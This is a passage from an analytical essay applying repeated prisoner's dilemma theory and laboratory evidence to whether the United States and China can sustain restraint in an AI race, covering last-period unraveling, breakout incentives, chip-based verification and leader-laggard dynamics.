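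The exact percentages are much less likely to carry over. Students knew their payoffs and the chance of another round, whereas governments have to guess both, and their guesses may differ. Dal Bó and Fréchette advise relying more on comparisons between treatments than on exact values of δ. We can therefore be more confident that a worse S discourages cooperation than that cooperation disappears at −15.

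Experience is a more serious difference. The students who responded strongly to δ had already played several games with different partners. The United States and China have one continuing relationship and no earlier AI race to learn from, which makes them more like players in their first game. In first games, people cooperated fairly often where theory predicts they won't and failed to cooperate where they had good reason to. Officials can study earlier arms races, but the lessons of nuclear weapons may not apply to software that improves every few months.

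Past restraint might give governments some protection when conditions worsen. Boczoń and colleagues moved some players from pairs to groups of four halfway through a session. At first, 60 percent still cooperated out of habit, though the new conditions were much less favorable to cooperation. Ten games later, players had seen how often cooperation failed, and only 17 percent still cooperated.

Laboratory experiments cannot impose ruinous losses. Everyone in Andres's experiment received at least 9.80 euros, including those who cooperated at the harshest payoff while the other player defected. The required-belief formula also assumes that players care only about their average payoff, which is reasonable for small sums. A government that thought it could lose its independence might put extra weight on avoiding the worst outcome. It would then need more confidence that its rival would cooperate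 than the formula requires.

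## Does a known end destroy cooperation?

In most of the experiments described so far, players did not know which round would be the last. When both do know, they face the last-period problem. Neither can punish the other for defecting in the final round, and without that threat, cooperation can break down in every earlier round too.

### Working back from the last round

Suppose A and B will play the standard prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times. In round 10 both defect, because no rounds follow. In round 9 each knows that the other will defect in round 10 whatever happens now, so neither can be rewarded for cooperating or punished for defecting, and both defect again. The same reasoning, which game theorists call backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Each player gets 10 points instead of the 30 they would have earned by cooperating throughout. The result is the same even if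 the game lasts a thousand rounds and the players value future points as much as present ones (δ = 1).

The argument depends on three conditions. First, it must be common knowledge which round is last, meaning that both players know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Second, it must be common knowledge that both players are rational and want only points. To defect in round 9, A has to expect B to defect in round 10. To defect in round 8, A has to think that B expects A to defect in round 10. By round 1, A is relying on a chain of nine such beliefs. Third, a single round must have only one equilibrium, as the prisoner's dilemma does. Otherwise the players could make their last move depend on what happened earlier.

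Reinhard Selten's chain-store paradox shows how far this reasoning can depart from common sense (Trockel 1986, *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*). A chain has a shop in each of 20 towns. In one town after another, a local firm decides whether to open a competing shop. If it does, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war. The chain earns 5 in a town where the local firm stays out, 2 where it shares the market and 0 where it starts a price war. The local firm earns 1 if it stays out, 2 if the chain shares the market and 0 if the chain starts a price war.

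In the 20th town the chain has nobody left to deter, so it shares the market. Backward induction then implies that it shares in every town, so all 20 firms enter and it earns 40. But if it fought the first seven entrants, the next nine might well stay out, and it would earn 45 from those nine towns alone. Selten found deterrence the more plausible outcome. Trockel asked what the eighth firm should believe after seven price wars that a rational chain would not have started. B has the same problem in the ten-round game if A cooperates in round 1, because backward induction rules out that move.

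### When the rival might be a reciprocator

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) relaxed the assumption about rationality. In its main model, B thinks there is a small chance, q, that A can only play tit-for-tat. Otherwise A is an ordinary player who wants as many points as possible.

The totals below, for ten rounds with the standard payoffs, show why a small q can matter even if B assumes the worst about an ordinary A.

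| B's strategy | A plays tit-for-tat | A always defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grim trigger | 30 | 9 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 |

B gains 16 points by starting cooperatively if A plays tit-for-tat and loses 1 point if A always defects. Starting cooperatively is therefore better on average when q, the probability that A plays tit-for-tat, is above 1/17, or about 6 percent.

But an ordinary A would not defect from the start. Once A defects against a cooperating B, B knows that A isn't a tit-for-tat player, and both defect from then on. A would earn a total of 14 points by defecting in round 1, but 30 by imitating tit-for-tat for eight rounds and defecting in the ninth, if B was still cooperating. So A has good reason to pretend, and B has even more reason to cooperate because B can work this out. The pretense loses its value near the end because B will defect in round 10 whatever A's reputation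 is.

Kreps and colleagues proved an upper limit on the number of rounds with a defection, which depends on q and the payoffs but not on the length of the game. If we ignore equilibria that are worse for both players than some other equilibrium, their formula for the standard payoffs rules out defection while more than 3 + 6/q rounds remain, which is 63 rounds when q is 10 percent and 603 when it is 1 percent. In a game of 1,000 rounds, a 10 percent suspicion would therefore keep both sides cooperating for at least the first 937. At either value of q, the formula doesn't rule out defection in a ten-round game, but Kreps and colleagues note that their limits are loose.

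The kind of doubt matters as well as the amount. Suppose B suspects that A prefers mutual cooperation to defecting while B cooperates, and everyone knows that B has ordinary payoffs. B will defect in the last round, so A would defect then too, even with those preferences, and backward induction again leads both to defect in every round. If each suspects the other of such preferences, cooperation until near the end is possible but not assured.

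Even if B is certain that A is an ordinary player, B can still cooperate. As long as A isn't sure that B knows, A may keep pretending not to be one, and B does better by cooperating.

Reputation can also support outcomes other than cooperation. In *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, Benoît and Krishna (1998) introduced a small chance that each player doesn't care about the outcome. In a long enough game, this allows almost any outcome that the folk theorem allows, including repeated exploitation of one side by the other. The more encouraging 1982 result depends on each player suspecting that the other plays tit-for-tat in particular.

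### A last round that can reward or punish

*Finitely Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1985) showed that cooperation can survive a known end even when neither player has any doubt about the other. This works when a single round has more than one equilibrium and each player gets more in one than in another. The players can then agree to finish with the better equilibrium if everyone has cooperated and with the worse one if anyone has not. Both endings are credible because both are equilibria. If the game is long enough, the players can come close to any average payoffs that the folk theorem permits.

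The stag hunt has two such equilibria. With the payoffs used earlier, each player gets 5 from mutual cooperation and 1 from mutual defection. Suppose A and B play nine rounds of the standard prisoner's dilemma and then one stag hunt, and both use grim trigger.

| A's choice | Points from that round to the end |
| --- | --- |
| Keep cooperating from round 9 | 3 + 5 = 8 |
| Defect in round 9 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
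| Keep cooperating from round 1 | 27 + 5 = 32 |
| Defect in round 1 | 5 + 8 + 1 = 14 |

A player who cheats in round 9 gains 2 points at once but loses 4 in the stag hunt, ending up 2 points worse off. Cheating earlier loses more. To deter cheating, the difference between the good and bad endings has to be at least as large as the gain from cheating. If that difference were only 1.5 points, one stag hunt would not be enough, but two in a row would.

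The game doesn't have to change at the end. Suppose a prisoner's dilemma has a third move, sabotage. If both sides sabotage, each loses 2 points, and a side that stops while the other continues loses even more. Mutual defection, worth 1 point to each side, is now the good ending, and mutual sabotage is the bad one. The 3-point difference is enough to sustain cooperation for nine rounds, with both sides defecting in the tenth.

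Benoît and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, recognized that such equilibria may not survive if the players can renegotiate. Grim trigger has the same weakness. After a defection in round 9, punishing the cheater by defecting in the stag hunt would leave each player 4 points worse off, so both would rather forget the offense and cooperate.

### Not knowing which round is last

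If every round has the same chance of leading to another, no round is known to be the last, and that chance acts as part of δ. But an uncertain end date is not always enough to sustain cooperation. Suppose both players know that the game will end somewhere between round 8 and round 12. If they reach round 12, both defect. In round 11 they don't know whether there will be another round, but they would both defect in round 12 anyway, so they defect in round 11 too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1.

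The argument that a known end destroys cooperation holds only if it is common knowledge that the game cannot continue past a particular round. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible.

Cooperation can also unravel in a game with no last round. In an example from their 1998 paper, Benoît and Krishna let the chance of another round start near 1 and decline toward one half without ever reaching it. Mutual cooperation is worth 2 points, mutual defection 0 and cooperating alone −3. If defecting alone yields 5, cooperation requires a continuation chance of at least (5 − 2)/(5 − 0), or 0.6. The chance eventually falls below that level, after about 160 rounds if its excess over one half shrinks by 1 percent a round. Both players can foresee this, so they treat the point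 where cooperation becomes impossible like a known last round and defect from the start. If defecting alone yields 4 instead, the threshold is one half, which the chance never reaches, so cooperation is possible if the decline is slow enough. The lack of a fixed end date would therefore not be enough to sustain cooperation between AI rivals if they expected their competition to become steadily more likely to end.

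### Fixed and random endings in the laboratory

People may cooperate more in a game simply because it is longer. To separate this effect from that of a known ending, Dal Bó (2005) compared games with fixed and random endings but the same expected number of rounds in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*. His 390 participants were undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after every round, and the game continued with a probability of 1/2 or 3/4, for an average of two or four rounds. In the other half, everyone knew that the games would last exactly two or four rounds. All the students also played single-round games, and nobody met the same partner in more than one game.

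The table shows how many students cooperated in each round, from their fourth game under each set of rules onward.

| Ending | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed, one round | 10% | – | – | – |
| Fixed, two rounds | 13% | 7% | – | – |
| Random, two rounds on average | 31% | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Fixed, four rounds | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |
| Random, four rounds on average | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |

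In the last round of the four-round games, students cooperated about as rarely as in a single-round game. When games ended at random but had the same average length, more than three times as many cooperated in round 4. Students in the random games already cooperated more in round 1, when both groups expected the same number of rounds. They were not overestimating how long the random games would last, since 93 percent of people in a separate test gave an estimate that was correct or too low.

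Payoffs affected cooperation as theory predicts. Dal Bó used two sets of payoffs, chosen so that cooperation was an equilibrium under only one of them when the continuation probability was 1/2. Both players cooperated in 19 percent of rounds under that set and in 3 percent under the other.

The gap in cooperation between games with fixed and random endings widened as players gained experience. From the first game to the tenth, cooperation across all rounds fell from 32 to 21 percent in the four-round games and rose from 40 to 46 percent in randomly ending games of the same average length. Economics majors cooperated less than other students when the ending was fixed, but Dal Bó found no significant difference when it was random.

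Even so, about a third of the students cooperated at the start of a four-round game, where backward induction predicts that nobody will.

### How slowly cooperation unravels

Past experiments had given conflicting answers about whether people learn to defect earlier in a game. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalyzed five of them, with 340 participants. In the three experiments with ten-round games, between 36 and 61 percent of players cooperated in the first round of their first game, and between 67 and 93 percent did so in the first round of their last game. In round 10 of that last game, at most 27 percent cooperated. People seemed to learn to cooperate at the beginning of a game and defect at the end.

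Embrey and colleagues then ran their own experiment at New York University, in which each person played up to 30 games and was randomly matched with a new partner after each one. Games lasted four or eight rounds. Under both sets of payoffs, players earned 51 each if both cooperated and 39 each if both defected. Under the harsher set, a player who defected alone earned 87 and one who cooperated alone earned 5. Under the milder set, those payoffs were 63 and 22.

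To predict who would cooperate, they adapted the required belief from the previous section, putting the number of rounds, H, in place of 1/(1 − δ):

p* = (P − S) / [(P − S) + H(R − P) − (T − P)].

For ten rounds of the standard game, this gives 1/17, as before. Grim trigger is never quite the best reply when the end is known, because defecting in the last round always earns more. But the formula still measures how risky it is to start by cooperating.

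| Payoffs | Rounds | Required belief | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 1–15 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harsher | 4 | 100% | 29% | 20% | 4% | 3% |
| Harsher | 8 | 41% | 49% | 57% | 8% | 4% |
| Milder | 4 | 41% | 49% | 45% | 10% | 4% |
| Milder | 8 | 19% | 80% | 88% | 9% | 3% |

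The games in the two middle rows last four and eight rounds but require the same belief, and first-round cooperation did not differ significantly between them. This counts against the explanation, often given by researchers, that people cooperate in long games mainly because they can't reason back through so many rounds. If that were so, the eight-round game should have produced more cooperation. A longer game seems to help mainly because it makes successful cooperation more valuable, while a player who stops cooperating after being cheated still loses only one round.

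With experience, most players settled on what Embrey and colleagues call threshold strategies. They cooperated until some chosen round, as long as their partner did too, and then defected for the rest of the game. In the eight-round game with the milder payoffs, play that fit this pattern rose from 57 percent in the first game to 89 percent in the last.

Threshold strategies explain how cooperation unravels. If your partner plans to defect from round 7, your best reply is to defect from round 6, and your partner's best reply to that is to defect from round 5. In practice, cooperation unraveled much more slowly. In the same eight-round game, the most common round for cooperation to break down, excluding round 1, came one round earlier for every ten games played. Meanwhile, players were giving up the haphazard early defections of their first games, which made the average first defection come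 later and hid the unraveling in some older studies.

Thirty games were too few to show where this would end, so Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each player and simulated a thousand games. With the milder payoffs and eight rounds, more than 80 percent of simulated players still cooperated in round 1 at the end of the simulation, but only 20 percent did so in round 4, 9 percent in round 5 and 1 percent in round 8. In the other three treatments, cooperation soon fell below 10 percent. It also fell below 10 percent, in fewer than 50 games, when the researchers gave the harsher payoffs to the players from the most cooperative treatment. The payoffs therefore explain more of the difference than the players do. Similarly, in the evolutionary simulations in Nachbar's *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1989), cooperation eventually died out,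 but partial cooperation could last for long periods first.

The evidence on reputation is mixed. Andreoni and Miller tested the 1982 model directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted behavior well. But when Embrey and colleagues removed the most cooperative players from their simulations, cooperation unraveled only somewhat faster. Their players also changed their expectations a good deal from one game to the next, whereas the 1982 model starts from a fixed suspicion about the rival. Some players may not have bothered to find the best reply. In the most cooperative treatment, several popular strategies earned only slightly less than the best one, so players had little reason to switch.

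Rival governments can't replay their relationship thirty times with new partners, so they wouldn't learn to defect early the way these students did, but they could still reason their way to it. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they expected their partners to do. The answers were generally accurate, and players expected behavior to develop differently in games with a fixed ending than in those without one. This suggests that people can anticipate the end and don't merely react once a partner defects.

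## Does belief in a final AI victory create a last period?

A last-period problem requires a round that both sides know is the last. People who believe that AI could bring a final victory usually don't have such a round in mind. They may hold any of four beliefs about how the competition would end, and each belief affects restraint differently.

| Belief about the end | Effect on restraint |
| --- | --- |
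| It comes on a date both sides know | Backward induction undermines restraint from the start, with exceptions |
| It comes on an unknown date, whatever either side does | The discount factor falls |
| A player's own move can bring it about | The rival may never get to retaliate |
| Nobody can reverse it | Patience stops making restraint easier |

Only the first belief produces the textbook last period, and it fits AI poorly. Oye observed that no experimenter sets an end to the dealings between states, and that governments generally don't know when the last one will occur. Experts don't agree on a date for AI. A 2023 survey of 2,778 of them estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that many now expect this within a decade and a few think it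 has already happened.

The end of a leader's time in office is the closest thing to a known end date. Oye expected leaders in their final term to care less about the future. But the state stays in the game and its rival can still punish it later, so a leader's final term lowers δ without creating a last round.

### An end at an unknown date

Suppose a government's patience alone gives it a δ of 0.95, and each round has a 10 percent chance of ending the competition, whatever either side does. Its effective δ is then 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855. With the standard payoffs, that is still well above the minimum for cooperation, which is 0.5 under grim trigger and 0.67 under tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat would fail only if the chance of ending exceeded 30 percent per round, and grim trigger only if it exceeded 47 percent. At 47 percent, the competition would last only about two more rounds on average.

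The hazard undermines cooperation more when holding back alone does great harm to a government. If S is −10 instead of 0, the confidence in its rival that a government needs before it cooperates rises from 23 to 53 percent when the hazard lowers δ from 0.95 to 0.855.

Restraint can survive even if the game ends with a winner, as long as nobody's conduct affects who wins. The prize then adds the same amount to the value of cooperating as to the value of cheating, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. If the winner is whoever is ahead at the end, the prize does affect that choice, because cheating can help a side get ahead.

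Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, used a game of this second kind. Participants played in pairs, each choosing between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, every round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game, reports that tied players split the prize. A winner could lose everything to a setback. The probability of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

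In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a single unsafe choice wins the whole prize instead of half. Even in the condition with the highest maximum risk, that choice carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback. Participants often chose unsafe development at all three risk levels. The experiment had no version without a prize, so it can't show how much of this behavior the prize caused.

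### When unraveling returns

Even when neither side knows when the game will end, restraint can collapse if both know that restraint will stop being worthwhile after some date, as in Benoît and Krishna's example. With a δ of 0.95 before accounting for the hazard, restraint would collapse today if both governments expected the hazard to rise above 47 percent in 2030 and stay there.

Both sides have to share this expectation, though. In *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, Salmi (2024) studied two partners who each privately know when they will leave. The first departure ends the game. If the two dates are independent, the partners can cooperate until the last round, and they need the same δ as if neither knew their date. A partner with two rounds left thinks the other probably expects to continue, so she cooperates once more to benefit from the other's cooperation in the final round.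 If the partners could see each other's dates, they would never cooperate.

Salmi then let a single event sometimes set both players' dates. If a player loses 1 point by cooperating and gives the other 3, the ordinary trigger strategy fails once the chance of a shared date reaches 50 percent. But unless the dates are certain to coincide, players in a long enough relationship can still cooperate for most of it. To do so, they have to start defecting at random as their own dates approach, so that each stays unsure of what the other knows.

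A confidential forecast of a decisive AI breakthrough is therefore less damaging than one both governments publicly accept, at least for this kind of unraveling. However, Salmi's departing partner wins nothing by leaving, whereas a government that privately expects to be able to win has a separate reason to abandon restraint.

### A move that ends the game

Oye distinguished military budgets from surprise attacks. A state that raises its budget this year faces much the same choice next year, so the game repeats. A successful surprise attack changes what both sides can do afterward, so the decision is more like a game played once. In AI, a slightly larger training run resembles the budget increase, while a breakout, which aims at a decisive lead before the rival can answer, resembles the surprise attack.

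Even so, peace is possible when players can end the game. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) models two groups that decide in each period whether to stay peaceful or attack, and any attack ends the game. If peace is worth π per period and a surprise attack is worth F in total, peace can last when F is no more than π/(1 − δ). With π = 3 and δ = 0.855, that limit is about 20.7 points.

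A breakout is a gamble, so its value depends on how likely it is to succeed. Let V be the value of continued restraint, K the value of an open race, and W the value of winning, each counted from now on. Let q be the chance that a breakout becomes decisive before the rival answers. If it fails, both sides race. Breaking out is therefore worth qW + (1 − q)K, and restraint holds if

V ≥ qW + (1 − q)K.

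Subtracting K from both sides and dividing by W − K gives the breakout condition:

q ≤ (V − K)/(W − K).

This example uses V = 20, the value of 3 points per round at a δ of 0.85, and K = 8, slightly more than the value of 1 point per round. If winning is worth 100, restraint fails once a government puts its chance of a decisive breakout above 13 percent. If winning is worth 30, restraint can hold until that estimate exceeds 55 percent. The table also shows results for governments that mind an open race more or less than this.

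| Value of winning (W) | Limit on q if K = 0 | Limit on q if K = 8 | Limit on q if K = 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 67% | 55% | 29% |
| 50 | 40% | 29% | 12% |
| 100 | 20% | 13% | 5% |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured V, K or W for any government. But they show that a breakout can tempt a state even when it will probably fail. At W = 100 and K = 8, the state would accept a one-in-seven chance of success.

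Gan's condition for deterring a secret advance during a pause is the same inequality with a smaller prize, so it holds even if the advance has as much as a 68 percent chance of success. Monitors would have to find secret programs more than five times as fast to lower that chance to 13 percent within the same response window.

The condition also helps show what advocates of breaking out have to establish. Mateusz, writing for the research organization Convergence Analysis, separated four claims that advocates of an American race tend to merge. The first is that an AI capable of giving a superpower a decisive strategic advantage is possible. The second is that American dominance would be good, which affects how large W is for Washington. The third is that the United States could build such an AI soon enough to justify the investment, which affects q. The fourth is that racing remains its best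 option even after China reacts. Someone can accept the first three and still reject the fourth, because even with a large W and a fairly high q, a breakout isn't worthwhile if V is high enough.

The limit applies to what leaders believe about q, and that belief can change quickly. If both governments expect q to pass the limit by some date, perhaps because the response window is shrinking, restraint can unravel backward from that date, just as it does with a rising hazard.

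Reputation can keep players cooperating until close to a known end, but it may help less here. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) finds that when players' own actions can end the relationship for good, fear of such an exit can remove the usual incentive to build a reputation.

States can also deal with breakouts by arming. In one outcome that Fearon (2011) derived for two equal states in *Arming and Arms Races*, both build weapons until a one-period breakout would no longer give either enough of an advantage. Two AI powers might likewise become safe from each other's breakouts by both becoming very capable. Their rivalry would then be stable, but they would reach that point by racing.

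### A victory that nobody can undo

Irreversibility does little harm to cooperation unless a player's own move can produce it. An asteroid strike would end the rivalry permanently, but neither side can cause one, so the possibility only lowers the discount factor δ.

In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, enough patience makes up for any finite temptation, because the cheater gains only once. A permanent victory pays in every later round. If restraint is worth v per round, open racing k and victory w, all forever, then V, K and W each contain the same factor, 1/(1 − δ). It cancels, and the breakout condition becomes

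q ≤ (v − k)/(w − k).

The condition for restraint no longer depends on the discount factor. With v = 3, k = 1 and w = 15, restraint fails once q exceeds 14 percent, however much weight the government gives to the future.

If victory lasts only n rounds and the race then reopens, the limit becomes (v − k)/[(w − k)(1 − δⁿ)], which again depends on how patient the two sides are.

| How long victory lasts | Limit on q at δ = 0.9 | Limit on q at δ = 0.95 | Limit on q at δ = 0.99 |
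| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 rounds | 35% | 63% | No limit |
| 20 rounds | 16% | 22% | 78% |
| Forever | 14% | 14% | 14% |

At δ = 0.99, a government would refuse a guaranteed victory lasting five rounds because of the long race that would follow, but it would gamble on a permanent victory if the odds against winning were less than six to one. So the shadow of the future can restrain a government that expects any AI lead to be temporary, but may not restrain an equally patient government that expects the lead to be permanent.

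Belief in a final AI victory does not create a last period in the textbook sense, because there is no fixed date from which both sides can reason backward. Instead, either side can choose a round and try to make it the last. Restraint can still survive, but only while such an attempt looks unlikely enough to succeed.

### A published version of the game

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, analyze a similar choice. They consider agreements that rely on secure processors attached to AI chips, which could prove to a foreign government what the chips had been doing. Each of two equal powers either complies or secretly violates the agreement to get ahead. Once one side detects a violation, both race without restrictions.

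They set the value of continued cooperation at 1. U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe, and P(doom) is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe for both sides. P(W | D) is the chance that the first side to defect goes on to win. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. Cooperation is stable if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that U(W) is at most 1.5 and P(doom) at least 10 percent. Defection then benefits the defector only if its chance of winning is above 74 percent, and they think good verification could plausibly keep the chance below that. The next table applies their inequality to other values.

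| U(W) | Limit on P(W \| D), no risk of doom | Limit at 10% risk | Limit at 33% risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 67% | 74% | Nearly 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 56% | 75% |
| 5 | 20% | 22% | 30% |
| 10 | 10% | 11% | 15% |

Formally, this is the breakout condition with V = 1 and K = 0. But P(W | D) includes victories after the rival responds, whereas q includes only those before the response. If a breakout that isn't decisive leads to an even race, a 74 percent chance of winning overall corresponds to a q of about 48 percent.

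Even perfect monitoring can't sustain cooperation if states value winning highly enough. If defection is detected instantly, the defector still has about a 50 percent chance of winning the open race that follows between equals. With a 10 percent risk of doom, cooperation therefore fails if U(W), the value of winning, is above about 2.2. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. States that valued territory and resources in proportion to the amount would have a U(W) between 2 and 10, and states content with what they already hold would have one near 1. Aarne and Petrie's favorable result depends heavily on leaders being closer to content.

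(They also state that cooperation is stable regardless of the defector's chances if P(doom) exceeds 1/U(W). Their own inequality gives 1 − 1/U(W), so for a U(W) of 1.5 a risk of 33 percent is enough, not 67.)

Aarne and Petrie also make the questionable assumption that defeat is no better than catastrophe. They concede that most states would rather be conquered by other people than destroyed by AI, which makes racing somewhat more attractive than their model implies. Some officials may instead prefer destruction to defeat. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang that the Cold War attitude of "Better dead than Red" could lead governments to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

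The type of agreement also affects P(W | D). If chips only report how they are being used, the victim of a violation can immediately put its own chips to unrestricted use, which keeps the defector's advantage small but could make the resulting race very fast. Chips that physically enforce the rules make violations harder, but a state that bypassed the restrictions would be racing a rival whose chips were still restricted. Tacit restraint involves neither kind of chip, so a defector's chances of winning would probably be better than in either case.

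### Fear of the rival's breakout

So far a government has compared restraint with its own breakout while assuming that the rival will hold back. Now let f be the chance that the rival is breaking out at the same moment, and L the value of losing. If both break out, they are in an open race and each gets K. If only the rival does, the government that held back loses with probability q and otherwise ends up in an open race. Restraint is then the better choice if

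q ≤ (V − K)/[(W − K) + (K − L) × f/(1 − f)].

The table keeps V at 20 and K at 8, and sets L at −100 to represent the loss of independence.

| Chance that the rival is breaking out (f) | Limit on q if W = 30 | Limit on q if W = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 55% | 13% |
| 10% | 35% | 12% |
| 25% | 21% | 9% |
| 50% | 9% | 6% |

Fear that a rival is breaking out most changes the behavior of the less ambitious government. If a government that values victory at only W = 30 thinks there is an even chance that its rival is breaking out, it becomes almost as hard to restrain as one that values victory at 100.

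Chassang and Padro i Miquel give one reason a side might put f as high as 50 percent even when both sides prefer restraint. They suppose that the two groups have slightly different private estimates of what peace is worth, so neither is sure what the other will do, and each has to consider what the other thinks it will do. Even when the estimates are almost perfectly accurate, peace between equals lasts only if a player who saw a 50 percent chance of attack would still do better by keeping it. The last row of the table uses this test, which is the same idea as risk dominance in the experiments. In Aarne and Petrie's main example, the test lowers the limit on the defector's chance of winning from 74 to 62 percent.

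So making a breakout less profitable isn't always enough to keep the peace. Chassang and Padro i Miquel show that if both sides acquire more weapons, attacking may become less attractive, but being attacked may become so much worse that peace breaks down.

### When only one side believes it

Restraint can fail even if only one government believes in a final victory. Suppose Washington values winning at 100 and Beijing at 30, and each thinks a breakout has a 30 percent chance of success. With the other values as before, Washington would break out even if it were certain that Beijing would not. Beijing would hold back if it trusted Washington, but would also break out if it thought the chance of an American breakout was above 14 percent.

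There is some evidence of such a difference. In September 2026 Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a commission advising Congress recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Mateusz reached a similar view in early 2025, concluding that the Communist Party wanted to lead in AI and use it to become richer and more powerful, but that AI was one priority among many and this ambition fell well short of seeking world domination.

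Public statements are limited evidence, because a government planning a breakout would have good reason to keep quiet. American policy is also inconsistent with a belief in imminent victory. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip sales to China, which would be odd if it thought the winner would take everything.

The belief could still spread. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of a race takes hold, and Mateusz says the commission's proposal could be a self-fulfilling prophecy. In the breakout condition, American talk of winning may raise W by persuading Chinese leaders that victory is possible and valuable, or it may raise f by persuading them only that Americans think so. Reassurance about American intentions would help lower f, but it wouldn't change the mind of a government that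 had itself come to want victory.

### The leader and the laggard

A country that is ahead in AI is harder to restrain because it has a better chance of a decisive breakout and less to fear from an open race if the breakout fails. In the following illustration, restraint is worth 20 to each side and winning is worth 100.

| | Leader | Laggard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of an open race (K) | 12 | 4 |
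| Chance that its breakout is decisive (q) | 20% | 5% |
| Highest q at which it would hold back | 9% | 17% |
| Value of breaking out | 29.6 | 8.8 |

If each side is sure the other will hold back, the leader breaks out and the laggard doesn't. But the laggard can see that the leader is tempted. If losing is worth −100, the laggard would break out once it thought the leader was at least 35 percent likely to do so. Its own attempt would almost certainly fail, but it would want to avoid holding back while the leader broke out.

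Aarne and Petrie suggest that a laggard could offer the leader concessions. In this example, the leader needs another 9.6 points to prefer restraint, and the laggard could give up 11.2 and still be better off than if it broke out. So a bargain is possible if the laggard can transfer value to the leader without much loss, for instance through trade. The laggard would want to make the concessions year by year, so that it could stop if the leader broke out. Such concessions are hard to arrange without talking, and the leader might accept several before breaking out anyway.

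Aarne and Petrie think even a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning might join an agreement. At their preferred U(W) of 1.5, the risk of doom would have to be about 17 percent or more. But they acknowledge that a country far enough ahead could use some of its lead to work on safety and reduce the risk, which would make racing attractive again. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued for staying ahead for this reason. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed China would not start a preventive war and Washington would actually use the lead for safety.

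Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that unequal strength always makes peace harder when each side is sure of the other's behavior, because the stronger side gains more by attacking. When each is unsure, inequality can help, because the stronger side has little to fear from a surprise attack and the weaker side would gain little by launching one. But the weaker side must still be strong enough to deter an attack. For AI, this suggests that a laggard with no realistic chance of winning threatens restraint less than a close competitor does, provided the laggard can still make the leader's breakout fail.

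Falling behind in a race may encourage recklessness. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often, and players who were ahead chose it less. The evidence is tentative because neither preregistered hypothesis was supported, and the researchers found this pattern only in a later exploratory analysis. When both players had just played safe, the effect of being ahead was statistically significant only if the analysis also accounted for the player's first move. The opponent's last move predicted a player's choice more reliably.

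The rules of the game may explain part of the pattern. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, so a player who was behind and took risks either caught up or lost nothing by trying. A country losing an AI race would be in the same position only if its haste could harm only the winner.

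## Could an AI lead be decisive and permanent?

A patient government might gamble on a permanent victory but refuse a temporary one, so restraint depends partly on whether an AI lead could last. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for "complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). Bostrom pictured a single project whose AI improves itself so fast that no rival stays close. Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that slower progress could also produce such a lead, but later wrote that his argument contained a big mistake.

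A lead could be decisive for a while without being permanent. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, points out that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. But the United States never used its bombs to stop the Soviet program, which makes the monopoly weaker evidence that an AI lead would be temporary. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the 80,000 Hours podcast that American leaders didn't want another war and thought the public would not tolerate a preemptive strike. A government willing to defend the monopoly by force might have kept it longer.

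### How a small lead could grow

A small lead might widen quickly if AI systems speed up AI research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Aschenbrenner, who thought it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". In those months, AI could advance from roughly human level to far above it.

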